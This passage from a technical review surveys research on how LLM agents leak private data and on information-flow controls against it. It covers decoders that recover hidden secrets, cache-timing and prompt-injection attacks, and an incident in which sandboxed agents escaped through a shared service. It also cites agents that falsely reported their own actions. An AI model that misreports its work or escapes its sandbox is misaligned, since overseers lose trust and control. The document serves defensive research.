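where p_open and p_closed are the chances of a violation with and without the marker in the context. Suppose a defence misses the marker in 10% of cases, the model obeys half the time when it sees the marker, and it never invents one. The risk is 5%. If a program also checks each tool call before running it and misses one forbidden call in ten, 0.5% of cases end in a forbidden action. This holds only if the checker misses no more than one in ten of the calls an attacker can actually provoke.

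The measured rates are rough. Zero violations in a cell's 16 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 17% even if the runs were independent, and they may not be, because the tasks closely resemble one another. The runs also don't show whether the other customer's record had any effect by itself, because the control run leaves out both the record and the comment asking for the marker. Comparing two different records under the same request, as with the clinic's files A and B, would isolate the record's effect.

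### Adding agents adds recipients

Many systems divide a task among several agents that pass messages to one another. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) tracked private values through such systems. They took 485 scenarios from corporate work, finance, healthcare and law, each originally written for a small group of agents with rules about who may see what. They ran each scenario in six layouts, with the language model Qwen3-32B in every role. They searched for exact matches to find literal disclosures and used a second language model to find paraphrases. On a labelled sample of 299 cases, the second model detected 30 of the 32 disclosures.

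| Layout | Number of agents | Scenarios in which an added agent received the value |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator and one worker | 2 | 0% |
| Coordinator and workers | 7 | 34.4 to 38.6% |
| Every agent connected to every other | 4, 7 or 10 | 43.1 to 47.8% |
| Hierarchy | 7 | 49.9 to 52.2% |

The ranges cover runs with and without an attacker. Most of the disclosure needed no attack. In the hierarchy, the rate was 49.9% without an attacker and at most 52.2% with one.

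The two-agent layout scored 0% only because it has no added agents to receive the value. In each of the six layouts, between 60.6% and 62.8% of scenarios still had an unauthorised disclosure somewhere in the system, so adding agents mainly changed who received a value that was already leaking. The number of agents mattered less than the connections between them. With every agent connected to every other and no attacker, the rate was 45.6% for four agents and 44.7% for ten.

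The rates also depended heavily on the model. In the layouts with added agents, GPT-5-mini disclosed the value to one of them in 57.1% to 65.8% of scenarios, and Gemini-3.7-Flash did so in 9.3% to 11.5%. Gemini's rate varied widely by kind of data. It rarely passed on structured items such as phone numbers and account numbers, but it passed on internal notes in 36.4% of cases and criminal history in 63.6%.

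Disclosure also depended on the software connecting the agents. In the hierarchy, some added agents could receive the value only through an intermediary. With AutoGen, where agents pass messages to one another, the disclosure rate fell from 34.0% when an added agent was one step away to 2.8% when every added agent was further away. With LangGraph, the rates were 55.9% and 60.3%, probably because it keeps a shared state that later agents can read, whereas in AutoGen each intermediary has to repeat the value. An intransitive policy for the LangGraph system would therefore have to include the shared state as a component.

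When a turn in the conversation made an ordinary request for confirmation, agents disclosed the protected value 25.9% of the time, compared with at most 2.7% for other kinds of turn. At the clinic, a probe could naturally include a question such as "this is the diabetic patient on Tuesday, correct?"

### A signal that may have come from run order

Ogundoyin and Ikram also looked for secrets that influence an agent without appearing in its output. They found 244 pairs of runs in which the two runs differed only in the protected value and neither disclosed it. They described each run by 33 structural features, such as the number of tool calls of one kind, and trained a classifier to tell the first run of a pair from the second. They repeated this for five conversation lengths.

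| Length in turns | Accuracy | Advantage over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 0.002 |
| 3 | 53.1% | 0.031 |
| 5 | 56.6% | 0.066 |
| 10 | 53.7% | 0.037 |
| 20 | 50.0% | 0.000 |

An accuracy of 56.6% on 488 runs is higher than chance would usually produce, but the classifier could have detected the order of the runs instead of the secret. The software had always generated the first run of each pair before the second, and several of the most useful features differed between the two runs in the same direction across pairs. For example, one kind of tool call was more frequent in the first run in eight pairs and in the second run in none, although nothing about the values themselves determined which came first. Ogundoyin and Ikram therefore do not count the result as a leak. They note that a clear answer would require a random order or several runs with each value.

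Their control with shuffled labels did not reveal the problem. When they assigned the labels "first" and "second" at random, the classifier's advantage fell to about zero. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to the run order as well as their link to the secret, so such a control can rule out mere memorisation but cannot show that the signal comes from the secret.

A separate test measured whether a language model could infer a protected value from text that did not disclose it, using one channel, two channels together, or the combined views of two agents. Across 179,098 cases, the model's output included 550 claimed successes, and a manual check rejected all of them. In 60 of the 550, one agent's view already contained the value word for word, so no inference was needed.

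### Routine tasks judged one run at a time

Agents also disclose data during everyday work, even when nobody is attacking them. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues report joint tests by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. The institutes wrote 12 tasks, such as welcoming a new employee, handling a refund and booking a flight. Each institute built its own version of the tools and ran three unnamed models ten times on every task, for 720 runs in total. A fourth model played the user and judged the runs against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether any email contained an access key.

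The share of runs that met every criterion for both correct work and safe data handling ranged from 15.0% to 58.3%, depending on the model, the institute and the half of the tasks being tested. Runs that did the task correctly were not always safe. In one task, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models completed every part of this task correctly, but none of their runs met all the safety criteria. The third model met every safety criterion in all 60 of its runs on Singapore's six tasks, but in only 33 of 55 completed runs on Korea's.

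The two institutes' figures differed even for the same tasks and models. On Singapore's tasks, the third model's work was fully correct in 35 of 60 runs in one institute's setup and 21 of 60 in the other's. The simulated user sometimes invented facts, which is one possible source of such differences. A low leak rate can mean that an agent never reached the step at which it might have leaked something, so the institutes excluded criteria that did not apply and reported their share, which reached 19.1% for one model.

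Agents' reports of their own actions proved unreliable. In the refund task, an agent recognised that it must not mention a customer's internal risk flags, listed them in its message to the customer, and then reported that it had not revealed them. In another run, an agent said it had booked flights, although the web page had never confirmed the booking, and added both flights to a calendar. Testers therefore have to examine the agent's messages and tool calls.

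Because these tests check each run alone, they can find a password in an email but miss subtler influence. In the refund task, the company's policy requires the agent to tell a flagged customer that the case needs specialised review and send it to a supervisor. An agent that does this can pass the safety criteria, but its reply still reveals the flag if unflagged customers get their refunds directly. A paired-run probe with a flagged and an unflagged customer would detect this, and the company could then decide whether to permit it.

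### Decoders trained on ordinary replies

Models can leak a secret number by avoiding it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a random number in their standing instructions and told them never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number. The researchers then made harmless requests, from lists of random numbers to recipes and stories, and trained decoders, mostly small language models, to guess the secret from the replies. For each model and each length of secret, they drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten replies per secret and request, keeping a tenth of the secrets for the final test.

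| Length of secret | What the decoder had to get right | Chance | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 digits | Whole number | 1% | 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 4 digits | Whole number | 0.01% | 82% for Claude Opus 4.6, 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 8 digits | Each digit | 10% | 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro |

These figures are best cases, because for each model and length Fairoze and colleagues report the combination of request and decoder that recovered the most. Every two-digit number in the test had also occurred in training, so the decoder only had to recognise the effect of a number it had already seen. A real attacker could also train a decoder on every two-digit number, because there are only 100. The 82% figure is more striking because the decoder had not seen the tested numbers in training. It came from a larger experiment, with 50,000 secrets and requests that depended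 on the digits already guessed. With fixed requests, the figure for the same model was 44%.

Fairoze and colleagues made a more cautious estimate for two-digit secrets by putting three other numbers in the context and testing the decoder only on secrets absent from its training data. Averaged over five splits of the data, the decoder recovered the secret 37.9% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 53.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results varied widely because each split left only ten secrets to test, but both averages are far above the 1% expected by chance. The decoder recovered the other numbers no more often than chance.

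Requests for lists of random numbers leaked the most, while stories, recipes and longer conversations revealed almost nothing about a two-digit secret. A single digit was easier to recover. In another test, the models answered real requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and the decoders saw the replies with every digit deleted. The decoders still beat the 10% chance rate for all six models. For Claude Opus 4.6, a decoder using numerical summaries of the text's meaning was right 61.3% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the best decoder used the length of the reply and was right 41.3% of the time.

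#### Personal facts

Fairoze and colleagues also tested personal facts that an assistant might remember about its user. They took 15 facts about one invented person, put a random selection in the context of Claude Opus 4.6, and had the model write routine texts. A trained decoder then predicted which facts were in the context. For comparison, a language model checked the same texts for explicit mentions of each fact.

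| | Facts in the context that it detected | Absent facts that it wrongly reported | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained decoder | 63.8% | 31.9% | 0.319 |
| Model that reads the text | 8.2% | 2.4% | 0.058 |

The advantage is the difference between the first two columns. If a fact is equally likely to be in the context or not, the decoder guesses correctly about 66% of the time and the reading model about 53%. One text was an email explaining changes in the user's productivity at work, and the context included the fact that she had read two books about adoption. The email never mentioned the books, but the decoder detected that this fact was in the context.

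Much of the decoder's lead came from accepting more false alarms. At the reading model's false-alarm rate of 2.4%, the decoder detected 14.0% of the facts, compared with the reading model's 8.2%. Some of the facts it detected may have been paraphrases that the reading model missed. The experiment also covered only one model and one person, and the decoder learned from texts about the same person's facts. The result therefore applies to an attacker who already has a list of possible facts and wants to know which ones the assistant holds.

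#### What the attack needs

The attacker must know which model the agent uses and be able to query it freely to train the decoder. If the secret is a number, the attacker must also know how many digits it has, and the agent's instructions must single out the value to protect. The decoder recovered nothing when the instructions only told the agent to be discreet in general. The attacker does not need the exact wording of the instructions, and a decoder trained once could work against every agent that uses the same model.

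The decoders did no better than chance on two of the eight models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, when the secrets had four or more digits. They still recovered single-digit secrets 99% of the time from Grok 4.1 Fast and 37% of the time from GPT-5.4 nano.

Fairoze and colleagues also found that hostile prompts can extract longer secrets from a simulated personal assistant.

#### Why avoiding a number can reveal it

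The proposed cause is suppression. Suppose a model must protect the number 47, and someone asks it for random two-digit numbers. If the model avoids 47, the number is missing from list after list while others keep appearing. A decoder has to learn which numbers the model tends to produce anyway, because a model's random choices are far from uniform. Fairoze and colleagues measure suppression as

1 − (how often the model produces the secret) / (how often a uniform random choice would).

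It is 1 if the model never produces the secret and 0 if the model produces it as often as chance would.

Across the eight models, those that suppressed the secret more also leaked it more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. This mostly reflects the gap between the models that leaked and those that resisted. Among the three leaky models that Fairoze and colleagues compared separately, the correlation fell to 0.50, but three models are too few for that to mean much. GPT-5.4 suppressed the secret more than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but leaked it less.

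When Claude Opus 4.6 had a long formal policy about the protected value, a decoder got 64% of the digits right. When the model had only a short request to keep the number private, the decoder got 5%, no better than chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about equally under every wording. These results add support for the proposed cause but don't prove it, because each figure comes from only ten secrets and a different instruction may change more than suppression. If the proposed cause is correct, a firmly worded order to keep a value secret can make a model's other replies depend on that value.

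Removing the number from the context would stop this leak, because the model would have no number to avoid. Alpay and Alpay's distinction between resisting and removing therefore matters even for a model that never prints the secret.

### Response times from shared caches

Companies that run language models for many customers often store the intermediate results of processing a prompt. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses those results, and the first word of the reply arrives sooner. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this by sending guesses at how another customer's prompt continues and timing the replies. A fast reply suggests a correct guess. Earlier studies recovered private prompts piece by piece in this way.

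The clinic's separate contexts for doctors and callers may not prevent this leak if the contexts share a cache. A prompt must match the cached text from the first word, so the attack is harder for someone who cannot control the beginning of the prompt. To test for the leak, the clinic would have to vary what a doctor sent earlier, keep the caller's request the same, and compare the reply times. A probe that runs each session on a fresh server would miss the leak.

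A separate cache for each customer closes the channel but loses much of the speed. In Yan and Zhang's measurements, isolating caches raised the typical wait for the first word by about 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load. Their system, Mirage, keeps the shared cache and counts how many different continuations people have tried after a sensitive piece of text. Once the count passes a limit, Mirage delays replies so that they look as if the server didn't use the cache. In their tests, this reduced the success of three known attacks to nearly the level of random guessing. The first few guesses can still reveal something, so the protection depends on setting the limit below the number an attacker needs.

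### Why the studies disagree about hidden influence

Ogundoyin and Ikram found no reliable sign that undisclosed secrets affect an agent's behaviour. In a study that tested something different, Fairoze and colleagues recovered whole numbers from harmless replies.

| | Ogundoyin and Ikram | Fairoze and colleagues, number tests |
|---|---|---|
| What the classifier had to guess | Which run of a pair came first | The digits of the secret |
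| Runs with each secret | One | Usually ten per request |
| Evidence from each run | 33 structural features | Usually the full text of the reply |
| Task | Office work by several agents | Mostly requests that call for numbers |
| Protection of the secret | Rules about who may see each field | An order to protect one number |

The first row matters most. Suppose a diagnosis of diabetes always makes an agent's replies longer than a sprained ankle does, and the run with diabetes comes first in some pairs and second in others. A classifier that has to identify the first run will find no consistent pattern, even though the diagnosis changes every reply. The pairs in the multi-agent study also contained different kinds of secret, such as salaries and medical facts. Its classifier could therefore detect a consistent effect of run order, but was unlikely to detect the kind of influence that Fairoze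 and colleagues measured. Its failure to find such influence is weak evidence that there was none.

The test that used a language model to work out missing values has a different limit, because it checked only for clues that a reader could follow. In the experiment with personal facts, a model that read the replies also did little better than guessing, but a decoder trained on many examples found a statistical pattern in them.

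Run order is less likely to explain the results of Fairoze and colleagues. Their shuffled-label control has the same limit as the one in the multi-agent study, but they drew the numbers at random, so there is no reason to expect the digits to follow the order of the runs.

Neither study shows how much a working agent leaks in this way. The strongest results come from secrets that the instructions single out and from requests for lists of random numbers, which a clinic would rarely make. To measure how much the clinic's assistant leaks, a tester would need a paired-run probe with realistic requests and a trained distinguisher.

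A marker test cannot detect this influence, and may give its best score to a model that leaks. When Fairoze and colleagues put the protected two-digit number among other numbers, Gemini 3.1 Pro never printed it, so a search for the number would have found nothing. The decoder still recovered it between 54% and 62% of the time.

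## What enforcement costs in working agents

Removing a secret from the context prevents even the leaks that a marker test misses, but the clinic's assistant has to read patient records to do its job. If a runtime keeps a single label for the whole context, this leads to label creep. Once the assistant reads one patient record, every later reply counts as Clinical, so the assistant can no longer answer the public.

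### Five requests in one context

Suppose the assistant handles five requests in a single context, and the redactor plays no part.

| Request | What the assistant reads | Label of the context | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A caller asks for the opening hours | Opening hours | Public | Sent |
| 2. The receptionist asks who is on duty today | Rota | Staff | Sent |
| 3. A doctor asks for a summary of a record | Patient record | Clinical | Sent |
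| 4. The receptionist asks who is on duty tomorrow | Rota | Clinical | Blocked |
| 5. Another caller asks for the opening hours | Opening hours | Clinical | Blocked |

The runtime blocks the last two answers, although neither depends on the patient record. If both callers had come first and the doctor last, all five requests would have succeeded. In a random order, the runtime blocks 2.5 of the five on average. A caller gets an answer only if they come before all three staff requests, which has a one in four chance. Each of the receptionist's requests succeeds only if it comes before the doctor's, which has an even chance.

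*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that reading more data cannot clear such a block, because each new item either leaves the context's label unchanged or makes it more restrictive.

Separate contexts solve the problem in this example. If the assistant opens one context for the rota and another for the record, the context used for callers stays Public and all five requests succeed. In ELBA, the Haskell system from *Language-Based Agent Control*, a subagent returns its result as a sealed value, and the main context's label rises only if the main model opens it. Hiding the record behind a variable name, as FIDES does, has a similar effect.

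With either method, the clinic still needs a declassifier if a later step depends on the hidden content. For example, booking a longer visit because the record mentions a wheelchair moves one bit from Clinical down to Staff.

Narrower labels can help within a single context. The clinic could label each field of a record separately, with the phone number as Staff and the diagnosis as Clinical. Looking up a phone number would then no longer raise the context to Clinical. Alternatively, the runtime could base each reply's label on only the inputs that influenced it. The fifth reply would then be Public again, but this requires a reliable way to tell which inputs influenced the reply.

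### How much the arrangement of agents can recover

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates label creep without a language model. The simulation generates 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each and divides the calls among five agents. Some calls bring in sensitive data, and an agent that receives or forwards such data is labeled sensitive from then on. The simulation measures the share of tool calls that bring in sensitive data or run with a sensitive label.

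With four sensitive calls per task, sending every message through a central agent raised this share by about 5 percentage points over an ideal arrangement, in which agents have exactly the direct links the task needs. A hierarchy added about 4 points and a ring about 3. Connecting every agent to every other did as well as the ideal, because no message had to pass through an agent that didn't need it. Adding agents and giving the sensitive tools to a few specific agents also reduced the spread of labels. But full connection takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for twenty, all of which the runtime has to monitor.

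Labels still spread in the ideal arrangement, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need declassification. A call with a sensitive label may still be permitted, so their measure is not a rate of failed tasks. Their simulated agents pass on only what the task requires, whereas Ogundoyin and Ikram's real agents passed on more. Among those real agents, connecting every agent to every other exposed private values to added agents more often than using a coordinator with workers did.

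### Three systems and their results

SPA, APPA and PACE try to restrict information flows without making the agent useless. Their evaluations count successful attacks, some of which involve data theft, but none measures leakage with paired runs. The table compares results with enforcement off and on.

| System and tasks | Attacks | Tasks completed, off → on | Successful attacks, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
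| SPA, 97 AgentDojo tasks | 949 runs with injected instructions | 53.0% → 29.0% | 0.4% → 0% |
| SPA, the same tasks split over several queries | Same method | 62.5% → 35.3% | 0.3% → 0.2% |
| APPA, 20 office tasks | Attacks built into the tasks | 90.0–92.5% → 88.0–90.0% | 30.0–39.5% → 0% |
| PACE, AgentDojo | Most successful group of attacks for each model | 62.6–75.7% → 59.7–75.3% | 48.0–100% → 0–8.1% |

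#### SPA

SPA is for agents that keep results from one query to the next. Its planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and a checker tracks the labels through the plan, including its conditions and loops. SPA stores each result with its label and shows later planners only a description, such as "invoice details from Monday". A later plan can use the stored value without the planner reading it, and the value keeps its original label.

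SPA completed almost half fewer tasks when the label checks were turned on. The checker rejected about 53% of single-query runs, usually because a plan used untrusted tool output in an action that required trusted data. For example, paying an invoice requires the account number on the invoice, which is untrusted. Integrity labels therefore caused most of the drop, rather than secrecy labels.

In return, the checks stopped four attacks in 949 runs that would otherwise have succeeded. Planning before reading had already stopped almost all the others. This count probably understates the value of labels, because the attack mostly tries to change the agent's plan, while labels also protect against a false account number in a correct plan. In the multi-query test, *SPA* reports two runs that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks even though the checker had rejected the plan. Two runs would account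 for the whole 0.2%.

#### APPA

APPA gives a blocked agent ways to continue. Before reading untrusted content, the agent can open a temporary branch of its conversation that starts with the same text and label. The branch reads the content and returns an answer in a format fixed beforehand, such as one of three types of visit, and the runtime discards the rest. A hidden instruction can still make the branch choose the wrong type, so the clinic has to decide whether to trust the answer. When the runtime blocks a call, it lists what would make the call acceptable, such as approval of that exact message by someone authorized to give it.

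Before running a call, APPA also checks what label the call would produce. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential file and emails it in one step, because a runtime that checked only the current label would detect the problem only after the email had been sent.

Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 episodes with three models on the 20 office tasks and 24 tasks from AgentThreatBench, which covers poisoned memory, hijacked goals and data theft. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes with APPA's full protection. Depending on the model and prompt, utility ranged from 64.2% to 76.7% on AgentThreatBench and from 87% to 91% on the office tasks.

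Recovery also raised completion rates on the office tasks. With one model, APPA completed 88% of them. It completed 56.5% without temporary branches and 35% without the suggested remedies, and no attacks succeeded in either case. Two FIDES configurations completed 36% to 46% and let 26% to 35% of attacks through. But the FIDES policies lacked some of the rules these tasks depend on, such as exact recipients and the required order of steps, so the comparison partly reflects the policies rather than the mechanisms. Kravchenko and colleagues state that APPA guarantees that releases are authorised and logged, but not general noninterference.

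#### PACE

For each tool call, PACE checks both whether protected or untrusted data could reach an unsafe action along recorded paths and whether the user's request authorises the action. Li and colleagues use probabilistic noninterference as a standard of comparison, but they do not claim that PACE satisfies it or prove a bound for any tolerance δ. An observer can still learn something from a refusal.

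The PACE proofs cover a strict version of the system, but all the experiments use a version in which the second check can restore a call the first blocked. A restored call is still authorised, but it may no longer be separated from untrusted or protected data.

An experiment on a smaller set of cases suggests why they allow this. The share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell from 76.8% to 13.6% with path tracking alone, and to 64.6% with the authorisation check alone. No attack succeeded against either version. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, the tracker proposed blocking or restricting 5,842 of 6,647 calls. PACE lost at most three points of utility across the full benchmarks, but on this smaller set of AgentDyn tasks, utility fell from 66.7% to 33.3%.

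The choice of attacks strongly affects all these results. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests because they found frontier models already resisted its standard attacks, but Li and colleagues report that the most successful group of attacks on AgentDojo worked at least 99.8% of the time against two of their three undefended models.

### How high could the true attack rate be?

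As with the planted marker, zero successes in n independent runs put the true success rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 0.23% for APPA's 1,320 episodes. But these episodes cover only 44 task designs, each run 30 times with different models, prompts and random seeds. If the 30 runs of a design tend to succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 44 independent results.

| Test with no successful attacks | Runs | Bound if runs are independent | Different cases | Bound if each case counts once |
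|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPA | 1,320 | 0.23% | 44 | 6.6% |
| SPA, single queries | 949 | 0.32% | 97 | 3.0% |
| PACE, adaptive search | 30 | 9.5% | 30 | 9.5% |

The difference matters to an attacker who can send the clinic 50 different letters. At a success rate of 0.23% per letter, the chance that at least one works is 11%. At 6.6%, it is 97%.

PACE has the weakest bound, but its test is the most relevant to a determined attacker because the search adapted its attacks to the defence. The search had up to 50 attempts per case and succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against the undefended agent. Li and colleagues' two-sided interval has an upper limit of 11.4%.

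### What Microsoft has released

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has emailed to ask about them. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. A reply based on both may therefore go only to Alex, so the runtime stops the agent from sending it to Marco, even though nobody has attacked the agent.

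Much of this is still experimental. The table uses MCP for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools.

| Component | Status |
|---|---|
| Labels on results from GitHub's MCP server | Available if the user turns them on |
| Enforcement in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line programming agent | Experimental, and only for some GitHub tools |
| FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework | Released, but marked experimental |
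| Gateway that adds labels to other MCP servers | Open-source prototype that supports some tools |
| Labels and policies in the MCP standard | Proposal still to be agreed |

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the Agent Framework release in May, but Microsoft's documentation calls the same feature experimental. Neither label indicates how many customers use it, and Microsoft gives no figures for how often enforcement blocks real users' work.

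Protection also depends on the policy's rules. Microsoft's sample policy for sending Teams messages allows any message written in a trusted context. In other contexts, it allows the message if everyone in the channel may read the content, and the system asks a person if not. This prevents an injected instruction from causing a release, but the first rule doesn't restrict who can read the message. If the system had labelled both of Alex's emails as trusted, an email policy of the same form would have let the sales figures go to Marco.

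### The dispute over tracking labels through a model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce security around it, and that persistent attackers keep getting past defences that rely on the model's judgement. The paper finds a failure of information flow in all eleven of the real attacks it examines. These attacks are selected examples, so they don't show how many attacks flow control would stop in practice.

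Li and colleagues give another reason why reviewing tools before installation cannot replace run-time checks. Two email tools could have identical code but different written instructions, one telling the model to use a fixed template and the other telling it to include a password. A reviewer whose evidence cannot distinguish the two tools cannot safely waive the run-time check for either.

One objection is that a capable agent will find a way around any enclosure. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, agents in separate sandboxes used a shared package service to communicate and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the enclosure was incomplete, because the service could make outside requests for the agents and let them share data. That explains this failure, but it means a runtime has to cover every shared service, which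 the paper acknowledges is difficult.

Another objection is that strict tracking blocks too much useful work. SPA's results and PACE's path tracker support this objection. APPA is the best answer to it so far, since it lost only a few points of utility on the office tasks. But APPA needs people or programs to approve exceptions and detailed rules for each tool, so some of the burden shifts from blocked tasks to writing and maintaining policies.

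The hardest objection is that nobody can track labels accurately through a model. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues warn that if each output takes the labels of all its inputs, everything ends up with every label and tracking becomes useless. In the tests in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), FIDES raised false alarms in 94 of the 140 cases where the data did not spread, and missed 23 of the 40 where the data had an indirect effect through the agent's decisions. The misses are consistent with FIDES's confidentiality guarantee, which does not cover what an observer learns from the agent's choice of action. The paper's own tool, NeuroTaint, did much better on both groups but wrongly flagged all 14 control cases with several sources or overlapping topics.

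*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* makes a different criticism, claiming that a language model performs all of FIDES's enforcement. But Costa and colleagues describe an ordinary program that checks the labels.

#### Graded labels and other estimates

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three ways to make labels more precise. The first is to use graded labels, with estimates of how much information an output contains about each source. The second is to run causal tests, removing or changing an input and measuring the effect on the agent's actions, much as in a paired-run probe. The third is to look inside the model for a simpler algorithm that a tracker could follow.

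Graded labels still need a cut-off, and many small leaks can add up to a large one. Causal tests can fail when the context contains the same fact twice. If a diagnosis appears in both the patient record and a referral letter, removing only one of them may not change the agent's output.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate influence from attention, the mechanism by which a transformer model uses earlier text when it processes later text. The paper proves that, to a first approximation, a small change to an input can affect the output only through the model's attention to that input. But a model can attend to text without using it, and text that gets very little attention can still decide the answer, so low attention does not prove that no information flowed.

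Sightline instead learns from labelled examples which inputs a model has used, and sets its threshold to miss about 1% of true flows on average. At that setting, it removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the labels from unused inputs in tests on four models. In a separate agent test, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels and let no attack through. It takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per model call.

The possible saving is smaller than it looks from these figures. In the open-source applications that Xu and colleagues studied, only 12% to 14% of inputs were unused, so even a perfect tracker would remove about one label in eight. An agent with a long context may have more unused inputs. The 1% rate also depends on new calls resembling the calibration examples, and an attacker can choose calls that don't.

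Sightline also counts an input as used only if the output visibly reflects it. The decoder in Fairoze and colleagues' study detected personal facts from texts that did not appear to mention them. So a reply could still violate noninterference even if Sightline removed a label correctly under its own definition.
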